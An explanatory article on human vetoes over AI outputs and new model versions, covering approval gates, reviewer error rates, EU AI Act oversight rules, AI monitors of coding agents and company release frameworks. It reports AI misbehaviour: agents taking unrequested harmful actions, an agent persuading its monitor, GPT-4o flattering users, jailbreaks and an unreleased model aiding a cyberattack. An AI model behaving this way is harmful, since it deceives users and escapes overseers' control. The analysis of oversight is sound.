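# Human vetoes over AI outputs and new model versions

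## What does it mean to reject an AI's output or a new model version?

A human veto over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the power of a person or body to stop the system's output, or a new version of the system, from taking effect. A doctor uses this power when discarding software's suggested diagnosis, and a company board uses it when keeping a finished model off the market. Whoever holds this power is an overseer, entitled to approve or refuse what the system does or which version of it people use.

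Oversight includes much more than refusal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a given task, by monitoring the system and intervening where necessary. The interventions it describes include correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior and retraining the system. Refusal requires less of the overseer than most of these, since a person can refuse a plan without having a better one. But the overseer still needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

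### Outputs, versions and plans

Most refusals concern a single output or action, such as a diagnosis, a paragraph of text, or a payment that an agent proposes to make. (An agent is an AI system that acts through other programs, such as by sending email or deleting files.) Overriding an output means setting it aside or reversing it after the system has produced it, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. The correction helps that patient but doesn't change the model, which may make the same mistake on the next scan of the same kind.

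Refusing a new model version works on a larger scale than refusing a single output. A developer trains a model by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until its responses to a large set of examples improve, then tests it and releases it to users. The developer later trains a successor version, perhaps with more data or a different method, to replace or extend the model in use. Refusing the successor before release keeps every output it would have produced from the public. But the overseer has seen almost none of those outputs and must guess from test results what they would be like.

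Approval of one version is weak evidence that the next should be approved. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, released in March 2025. Google found that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and thought revised versions might reach the critical level itself within a few months.

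An autonomous plan is a series of steps that a system would carry out on its own after a single approval. Suppose a company asks an agent to halve its storage costs, and the agent proposes to delete old files, move the rest to a cheaper supplier and cancel the present contract. An overseer who reviews each step as it comes up is still accepting or rejecting individual actions. If she approves the whole plan at the start, she is relying on a forecast, because the right way to cancel the contract will depend on how the move went. An extreme example is a plan for humanity's future, which a "Last Judge" would accept or refuse in a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

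### Refusing, advising, editing and choosing

Political theorists worked out most of the vocabulary for rejecting proposals long ago. Book XI of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) separates the power of resolving, the right to make a rule or amend someone else's, from the power of rejecting, "the right of annulling a resolution taken by another". A veto in the strict sense is a power of rejecting, so its holder can stop a proposal but cannot change it.

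Veto powers range from refusing a whole proposal to rewriting it, and *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller, 2017) describes this range for presidents and legislatures. Under a simple veto, the president must accept or reject the whole bill. An item veto lets him strike out parts of it. A "constructive" veto lets him rewrite the bill, which makes him one of its authors. Similarly, a programmer who supervises an agent may have to accept or reject ten file changes as a batch, or she may be able to strike out two of them or edit the files herself. Striking out parts goes further than refusal because it can leave something that nobody proposed, such as eight changes that only worked together with the missing two.

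Choosing among options is also different from having a veto. Someone who must pick the best of four drafts influences the result but has no veto unless they can reject all four. Advisers can also have a lot of influence without a veto. The Irish president must hear the Council of State before referring a bill to the Supreme Court, but may ignore its advice. Bulmer (2017) explains in *Presidential Veto Powers*, a guide for people who design constitutions, that if the advice bound the president, the real power would lie with the advisers.

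### What fixes the force of a veto

Two overseers can both hold a veto in the strict sense but have very unequal power. Most of the difference comes from what the veto covers, who holds it, whether it applies before or after the output or new version takes effect, what happens after a refusal, and who can order another attempt.

Often someone other than the reviewer decides which actions the reviewer sees. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, other rules approve the low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest. The designer sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Reviewing more actions does not always make the veto stronger, because people who face too many requests start to approve them by reflex. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)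 suggests that designers consider automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. This is sensible if the users were reading the requests, but if they were approving by reflex, it removes the chance to veto actions that nobody was really checking.

Who holds the veto matters because refusing can go against the holder's own interests. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may be less free to act on the same test results than an inspector from outside the company.

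An approval gate is the strongest arrangement in terms of timing, because nothing proceeds until an overseer says yes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reserves these gates for actions such as deleting data or sending money. For less serious actions, the agent goes ahead, notifies the user and offers an undo. The guide counts sending an email among these recoverable actions, which seems too lenient because the recipient may read it before the user can undo it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Of the three, only the human in the loop can be sure of acting before a decision takes effect.

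The fallback is whatever happens if the overseer refuses. When a president's veto of a bill holds, the old law stands. When a committee refuses a new model version, the old one usually stays in use, though a competitor may release a similar model the following week, in which case the fallback includes that model too. A veto procedure also needs a rule for when the overseer does not respond. Bulmer contrasts Argentina, where a bill that the president has not returned within ten working days counts as approved, with Benin, where an unanswered bill counts as vetoed. Designers of AI agents must likewise decide what an agent does when a user does not reply. It can ask again, fall back on a safe default or give up. If it carried out the original action, the user would have had a chance to object, but their approval would not have been required.

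A re-run is a new attempt, with or without changes, at a decision that an overseer refused. Bulmer notes that in Costa Rica, legislators who fail to override a veto cannot propose the bill again in the same session. At the opposite extreme, a chatbot's "regenerate" button allows a new attempt with one click.

The table shows the five features for three invented cases. A superintelligence (right-hand column) is an AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

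| | Clinician refuses a diagnosis | Company committee refuses a release | Reviewer refuses a superintelligence's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the veto covers | One suggestion for one patient | One successor version, for all outside customers | The entire plan, including steps years away |
| Who holds it | The treating doctor | Five managers whom the chief executive appoints | One person whom the builders choose |
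| Before or after the effect | Before treatment starts | Before public release, but after weeks of use inside the company | Before the first step, with no undo later |
| Fallback | The doctor diagnoses unaided | The old model stays on sale; a rival may launch its own | The system takes no action |
| Who may order a re-run | The doctor, at once | The research team, after more training | Nobody, unless the builders wrote a rule beforehand |

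The committee can veto the release of a new version, but not its use inside the company. The company's engineers have been working with the version for weeks by the time the committee meets, and they can continue after a veto.

### Binding and advisory refusals

A rejection is binding if it takes effect unless a stated procedure reverses it, and advisory if it takes effect only when the people in charge choose to follow it. Suppose two banks buy the same new version of a loan-scoring model, and a reviewer at each bank writes the same memo rejecting it because it turns down too many sound applicants from one district. At the first bank, the computers cannot load a version without the reviewer's signature, and only the board can reverse her, by a recorded vote. The bank keeps using the old version. At the second bank, the memo goes to the head of lending, who files it and switches to the new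 version anyway.

A binding veto can still be overridden. Congress can override an American president's veto by a two-thirds vote in both houses, but the veto stands until its opponents find those votes. By Bulmer's figures, Congress overrode only 16 of the 173 vetoes between Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the end of Barack Obama's first term.

In medical research at American universities and hospitals, for example, either the institution's officials or its ethics board, known as an institutional review board, can stop a study on human subjects. Under the rule in eCFR's *Review by institution* (eCFR is the US government's online text of federal regulations), officials may turn down a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not.

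In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a position paper on military uses of AI, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) take these boards as one of their models. They argue that ethics review without the power to block can itself do harm, because documenting that concerns were considered becomes a substitute for changing the decision. They use a toy model to calculate how much responsibility remains enforceable along a chain of institutions. With n institutions, and a probability α that each further one coordinates with the rest, the enforceable share is αⁿ⁻¹/n, or about 13 per cent for six institutions and α = 0.95. They assume that a binding veto makes the share 100 per cent, so the model illustrates their view but doesn't support it. The boards' record is better evidence, though Sahoo and colleagues concede that the boards vary in quality, can be undermined by pressure inside an institution, and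 have no authority over what others do with published findings.

### False approval and false rejection

Even a binding veto depends on the overseer's judgement, which can fail in two ways. She makes a false approval when she accepts something she should have refused, and a false rejection when she refuses something she should have accepted. Researchers use other names for these errors, and don't use them consistently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "false alarm" for rejecting correct work, while *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses it for accepting incorrect advice.

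Reducing false approvals usually increases false rejections, and vice versa. Suppose an overseer finds each output more or less suspicious and refuses those above a certain line. Flawed outputs look more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look odd and some flawed ones look fine. Suppose also that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, with the averages two standard deviations apart. If the line is halfway between the averages, she accepts about 16 per cent of the flawed outputs and refuses about 16 per cent of the sound ones. If she lowers the line by half a standard deviation, false approvals fall to about 7 per cent, but false rejections rise to about 31 per cent. Moving the line cannot reduce both rates. To do that, she has to get better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. If the averages were three standard deviations apart, a line halfway between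 them would bring both rates to about 7 per cent. Psychologists call this model signal detection theory, the distance between the averages sensitivity, and the position of the line the criterion.

Chen and colleagues found that some AI overseers rejected more good work when the assistant described in detail how carefully it had checked it, though they caught nearly every error either way. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations that were either correct or in breach of one of the user's requirements, and the study analysed 4,551 of their judgements. Some recommendations came alone, and others came with a more or less detailed account of the assistant's checks. The overseers rejected at least 99 per cent of the faulty recommendations with or without an account. With detailed accounts, the most susceptible model's false rejection rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent, while two models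 from the developer Anthropic barely changed. An overseer that catches every error may therefore be rejecting nearly everything else as well. The percentages are no guide to how people would do, because these overseers were machines and the evidence of every error was in front of them.

When errors are rare, a stricter overseer rejects many sound outputs for each additional flawed one she catches. Suppose 10 outputs in every 1,000 are flawed. With her line halfway, the overseer in the worked example catches about eight of them and rejects about 157 sound outputs. With the stricter line, she catches roughly one more flawed output and rejects almost 150 more sound ones.

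How readily an overseer should reject an output depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the output is flawed, A the harm from a false approval and R the harm from a false rejection. Rejecting is better when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × R. If the two harms are equal, the overseer should reject when a flaw is more likely than not. If a false approval is 99 times as harmful, she should reject when p is over 1 per cent. R depends largely on the fallback: a doctor who rejects a good suggestion may lose a few minutes, whereas a committee that rejects a good model may send its customers to a worse one. For a superintelligence's plan, A could be as large as any harm can be, which is a reason to reject the plan on the slightest doubt. But the overseer would still have to estimate p by examining a plan that its maker understands far better than she does.

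## How well do people use a veto over individual outputs?

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to reject individual outputs of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or assesses who qualifies for public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the provision as it stood in July 2026, requires that an overseer be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (paragraph 4(d)). The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much (paragraph 4(b)).

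Under paragraph 4(d), an output can take effect without anyone approving it, as long as somebody was able to object. Paragraph 5 requires approval for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so each of the two holds a veto. A wrong match in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum can lead to arrest or deportation, but the two-person check does not apply in these fields where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

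Neither rule applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses above and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

Placing a person next to the system will not be enough to satisfy Article 14. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot actually overturn its output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, doubts that a regulator could verify that a reviewer can do this. A regulator can check that a company appointed and trained a reviewer, but that is a poor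 guide to whether the reviewer would catch a bad output.

### The gate and the judge

An approval gate also needs someone to decide what to let through. Engineers can make the gate itself very reliable. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that worked near people and requested risky actions, sometimes with human approval and sometimes without. Their gate blocked every unapproved request, all of which went ahead when they removed it.

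No human took part in this test, however. The computer generated the approvals at random, and the gate would have worked equally well for a reviewer who approved requests without reading them. The experiment therefore tested the gate but not how well people judge requests, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

The evidence about human judges is less encouraging, and some of it comes from experts working in their own field. In a 2023 randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians used MRI scans to diagnose ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. Each clinician worked both with and without AI help, in random order. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help.

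This figure is a share of errors, so it doesn't show whether the AI's help did harm overall. Suppose clinicians make 20 errors per 100 scans on their own and 11 with AI help, and that 5 of the 11 come from following the AI's mistakes. Automation bias would then account for about 45 per cent of the errors with AI help, even though the help had nearly halved the total. But the clinicians' power to override the AI was supposed to prevent those 5 errors.

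The software in the study is also out of date. A newer system might make fewer mistakes, but its reviewers wouldn't necessarily be better at catching them. Bauer argues that people get worse at overriding a system precisely when the system is good. If so, a doctor who has agreed with the software on 500 scans in a row is badly prepared to notice a mistake on the next one.

A reviewer can even make the results worse. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that oversight might achieve, in increasing order of difficulty: the overseer might take over when the system fails, spot and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The last requires the overseer to reject bad outputs and leave good ones alone. The research they cite on how this goes wrong is also a few years old now. They cite Green and Chen (2019) as finding that human oversight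 can introduce its own errors and biases, and Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) among the evidence that overseers miss wrong outputs or fail to intervene effectively. They also cite Green (2022), who studied oversight of government algorithms, for the possibility that people may be unable to perform some kinds of oversight.

### How often programmers refuse

Newer evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. A later Anthropic report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97 per cent.

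A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. But other figures in the later report suggest that many users did not want to review commands at all. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

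Testing whether the remaining users read the requests required knowing which requests they should refuse. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Given the same commands, "auto mode", in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 (89 per cent).

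Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click "approve" from the start.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, which became the default for many of its customers a week after the report came out. The testers were working in a test environment, where a deleted file would do them no harm, and a programmer might be more careful with her own work. The report also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused in the same study, which a fair comparison would need. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated,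 which should have made them more careful. And even a reviewer who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers would still have missed more than half.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. Another weakness is that an AI model did the grading.

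The same users were much more willing to refuse plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presented before starting work. Some of those rejections probably had nothing to do with danger, since a user may turn down a safe plan because she wants something else. Still, a plan comes at a natural pause and involves a decision the user cares about, whereas permission requests arrive by the dozen while she is trying to do other things.

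### Why most refusals are mistaken

Besides boredom, frequent false alarms discourage reviewers from refusing outputs. When harmful outputs are rare, even a very good reviewer is wrong most of the times she refuses.

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, 10 of which are harmful, and stops 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 2 per cent of the good ones. She stops 8 harmful outputs and about 200 good ones, so about 96 per cent of her refusals are mistaken. She has still done a good job, because her review reduces the share of harmful outputs from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,900 among those she approves.

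The mistakes happen because harmful outputs are rare, not because the reviewer is bad at her job. If half of the 10,000 outputs had been harmful, the same reviewer would have stopped 4,000 harmful outputs and 100 good ones, and nearly all of her refusals would have been right. Tests often use mixtures like this. In another part of their simulation, Qin and colleagues included an unauthorised action in about half of the trials, and their system blocked 490 such actions and refused no legitimate ones. They warn readers to expect false rejections in real use, where the line between allowed and forbidden actions is less clear.

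This could easily make a reviewer less willing to refuse, because the feedback she gets is mostly about her mistaken refusals. Each one has a visible result, such as a customer kept waiting or a colleague who comes over to explain that nothing was wrong with the output. She makes 25 of these mistakes for every correct refusal. A correct refusal prevents the harm, so there may be no evidence that she was right. The 2 harmful outputs she approved may not be discovered for months, if ever.

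Suppose a reviewer stops 8 of 10 harmful outputs but also mistakenly refuses 200 good ones. She then becomes more reluctant to refuse and cuts her mistaken refusals to 20, but gets no better at telling good outputs from harmful ones. Under the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, she would now stop only 5 of the 10 harmful outputs. Her record would look better, because one refusal in five would be right instead of one in 26, but she would let through 5 harmful outputs instead of 2.

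The reviewer's earlier, stricter policy led to 180 more mistaken refusals and stopped 3 more harmful outputs, so it was the better policy if a harmful output does more than 60 times the damage of a mistaken refusal. A command that could delete a company's customer records easily meets that threshold. But the reviewer and her colleagues have to deal with the mistaken refusals every day, while the damage from harmful outputs would mostly fall on other people.

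The decline in Anthropic's experiment took place within a single session, so habit or boredom is a more likely cause than weeks of being corrected. A reviewer in an ordinary job would be exposed to both kinds of influence.

### What might make reviewers better

Giving reviewers more time is the obvious remedy, and Gaube and colleagues include it among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. But reviewing 10,000 outputs takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds each, and about 833 hours at five minutes each. Unless an employer hires ten times as many reviewers, people will review fewer outputs, and some other process will have to select which ones.

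An automatic filter could choose which outputs a person reviews. In an early version of auto mode, Anthropic used a quick first check that blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of harmful ones. If a filter with those rates first checked the 10,000 outputs, it would flag about 860, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. A person spending five minutes on each flagged output would need about 72 hours. If she still stopped 80 per cent of the harmful outputs and 2 per cent of the good ones she saw, she would mistakenly refuse about 17 good outputs instead of 200. In practice she would probably refuse more, because the good outputs that reached her would be ones that look suspicious. The 6.6 per cent miss rate is also based on only 52 real examples of harmful actions, so the true rate could be much higher.

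In Anthropic's design, the second check was another AI review instead of a person. It cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 per cent, but the two checks together let through 17 per cent of the harmful ones. Anthropic called this a big improvement for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action. Even after making auto mode the default, Anthropic recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. This makes sense if those people are careful, but Anthropic's own experiment gives some reason to doubt that they are.

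Reviewers might also do better with information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the model that reviews its actions, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also hides what the agent reads, such as web pages. When Anthropic put this material back, the reviewing model did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite error, in which an agent's account of its own work led some AI overseers to reject good recommendations. But hiding this material can also remove useful evidence. For example, if the agent asks to cancel a particular job on a server, the reviewing model cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

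Both of those results concern machine reviewers. A doctor could do the equivalent by writing down her own reading of a scan before seeing the software's. The software then couldn't influence her first reading, though she might still abandon a correct one afterwards. In other jobs, reviewers may not have independent information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software built on another company's language model. The software's maker may be unable to get the technical details it needs about that model, which makes it hard for the employer using the software to oversee it.

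A second reviewer, as in Article 14's two-person check, should catch some of what the first misses. Suppose two reviewers of the kind in the example each check all 10,000 outputs, either can refuse an output, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they would stop 9.6 of the 10 harmful outputs but also refuse almost 400 good ones. The table compares this with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Harmful outputs stopped, out of 10 | Good outputs refused, out of 9,990 | Share of refusals that are mistaken |
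|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 200 | 96% |
| The same reviewer, grown reluctant | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Two reviewers with unrelated mistakes | 9.6 | 396 | 98% |
| A filter, then one reviewer | 7.5 | 17 | 69% |

This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check of that assumption, because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands. Auto mode missed 116 of them. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, but Anthropic reports that they caught only 6. Adding a human to auto mode would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Perhaps the commands that auto mode missed also looked harmless to people. Article 14 says that the two people must confirm a match "separately", which should stop one from copying the other,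 but both could still confuse the same two faces.

Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without being punished for it. After a mistaken refusal in auto mode, the agent usually learns why its action was blocked and tries another way to do the job. The user hears about it only if the agent gets stuck or needs a decision. Mistaken refusals rarely have such minor consequences for human reviewers. An employer who rates reviewers by how often their refusals are right rewards the reluctant reviewer in the table, who lets through more than twice as many harmful outputs as she would if she were stricter.

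A fairer measure would be to plant outputs known to be bad, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewer stops. A regulator could plant them too, which would partly answer Bauer's worry that outsiders cannot verify an overseer's ability. Planting might also help morale. If an employer added 50 planted outputs to the 10,000 and the reviewer stopped 80 per cent of them, about one in five of her refusals would be right, instead of one in 26. She would match the reluctant reviewer's record without letting any more harmful outputs through. It is unclear whether this would keep reviewers alert for months once they know about the planting.

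Another approach is to restrict what the machine may do. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, describes a system that ranks households needing humanitarian aid. It may queue cases for human review but may never reject anyone itself. Nowak has reason to worry about rejection by machine, since by his account a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest rural households missed 53 per cent of those it should have reached. However, he tested his system on an invented population and has not yet trained it on real data. His tests show that the model can recover patterns he put into that population, but they did not measure how well people judge the cases it sends them.

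The rule is also weaker than it sounds, because a low place in a queue can amount to a rejection. If the money runs out after 1,000 households, the household in 5,000th place gets nothing, although neither the machine nor a person has refused it. Similarly, in the hiring process that Punzi and colleagues describe, software scores the applications and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. She can turn down anyone on the shortlist, but may never see a good applicant whom the software ranked too low. To catch such mistakes, she would also have to look at some low-ranked applications, perhaps a random sample.

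A requirement for human review may be impossible to meet where experts are scarce. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis in countries such as Tanzania and can work without a trained reader on site. A patient whose X-ray the software wrongly classes as clear may go home untreated before anyone has had the chance to object. Brown and Yamoah want human override to be a requirement for such systems. But if a person had to confirm every clear result, they would have to look at most of the X-rays, and clinics use the software because they have nobody to do that. A less demanding safeguard would be to let patients ask for a human to check their result, which Brown and Yamoah say patients have no formal way to do.

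## Who inside a company can stop a new model version?

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the chief executive and the board of directors can stop a new model version. The specialists who study the test results can only advise them. OpenAI set up this arrangement in December 2023, a month after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. The Straits Times reported at the time that a "preparedness" team would test models and report monthly to an internal advisory group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board. Altman and his leadership team would decide on each release, and the board could reverse their decisions.

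### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps this order and describes the steps in more detail. It covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three of them: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High threshold and a Critical threshold, with Critical reserved for unprecedented dangers.

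Suppose OpenAI's researchers finish a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. Before release, staff run automated tests on a variant that almost never refuses a dangerous request, so the scores reflect what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study, which may include trials by outside experts.

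If the model has reached High, staff write a second report on how someone might misuse it, which safeguards are meant to prevent that, and how well they work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

Even a finding that the safeguards are inadequate is only advice. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, so its members cannot block a release by delaying their report (the framework's term is "filibuster"). The same leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership could easily decline to reappoint a member who objects often.

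An advantage of this arrangement is that one person is answerable for the result and can weigh risks against benefits that a safety panel might neglect, such as a model's value to people who defend computer networks. But it leaves the people who know most about the danger without a veto.

OpenAI's board can veto a new model. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. However, OpenAI's safety framework does not require the board's approval before a release, so a model could be in use before the directors object. The board could still withdraw a model that runs only on OpenAI's computers, but not one whose files other people have downloaded.

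The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for the change. The committee stayed within the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The committee can halt a release even when the model meets the framework's requirements, so it can act on dangers the framework doesn't cover. Because OpenAI made these commitments to public officials, its executives cannot simply drop them from the next edition of the framework.

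Even so, the committee's reviews depend on the quality of the testing behind them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about the preparedness team, which is responsible for that testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists.

### What would excuse going ahead

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, staff would rate each model "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" for each type of risk, and the company would release only those rated "low" or "medium". The ratings took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model could still qualify if its safeguards lowered its rating enough.

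The 2025 framework replaced the cut-off with a judgement. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This may be more realistic, since a test score is a crude measure of how well safeguards would hold up against a real attacker. But an outsider could check a published rating against the old cut-off. The new standard is harder to check because the chief executive decides what is sufficient, unless the board disagrees.

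OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that refusing to release a model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a rival's model already helps criminals write malicious software, and OpenAI's would help them no more than that. Withholding it would deprive honest users of the model and barely inconvenience the criminals. But the least careful developer then sets the standard, because OpenAI only has to be somewhat more careful. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions hold.

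Anthropic has gone further in making its restraint depend on what its rivals do. The 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy left release decisions to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can choose most of the directors. The policy gave neither body a specific power to reverse a release, though a board can always overrule or replace its chief executive. Anthropic also pledged to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

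Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. But developers in a close race rarely have a significant lead, so the commitment lapses when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's test is also weaker than OpenAI's, which requires that a rival has released a dangerous model with poorer safeguards.

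Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, leaves the decision to internal committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company may publicly release a model that has reached a danger threshold only after one of these committees accepts the written case for its safety. A September 2025 revision extended such reviews to some large-scale internal uses. The framework names no separate body that could reverse a committee's approval. Google also warned in the February version that its own adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections.

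Companies can also rewrite their rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but the chief executive decides on them, as he does on releases, again subject to the board. Anthropic's 2024 policy was stricter, requiring the board to approve any change, but Anthropic still dropped its pledge to pause.

The firmest rule in OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra. It paused some of the work, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

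Less than a month later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach Critical and said that its protections had been significantly strengthened. For example, OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help. By OpenAI's figures, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's refusals, though other safeguards, such as account monitoring, might catch some of these. The halt rule therefore gave OpenAI time to improve its safeguards, but the company itself decided when they were good enough.

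### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

Any of these frameworks might have missed the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's framework, published ten days earlier, covers only severe harm and expressly leaves risks from persuasion to other policies.

According to OpenAI's account, published that May, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model scored well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so the testers had no score to support their concern. The company released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

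The testers' objection was advisory, and the executives who overrode it did not have to follow any special procedure. The withdrawal worked because OpenAI controlled the computers that ran the model and still had the previous version, but it could not undo conversations people had already had.

OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. This gives testers' doubts more weight but doesn't give testers a veto, because someone else still decides whether a doubt is serious enough to stop a launch.

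### Pausing a model that staff already use

A company may also need to stop its own employees from using a model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work on a task for a long time with little supervision. Such a pause cannot prevent harm that the model has already done. The 2025 framework applies to some agents that only staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

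A model can also do serious harm before its release. That summer, Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

In August, OpenAI extended its restrictions to training. It had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. Many projects involving Astra or cyberattacks also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, the vice-president responsible for research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" in the meantime.

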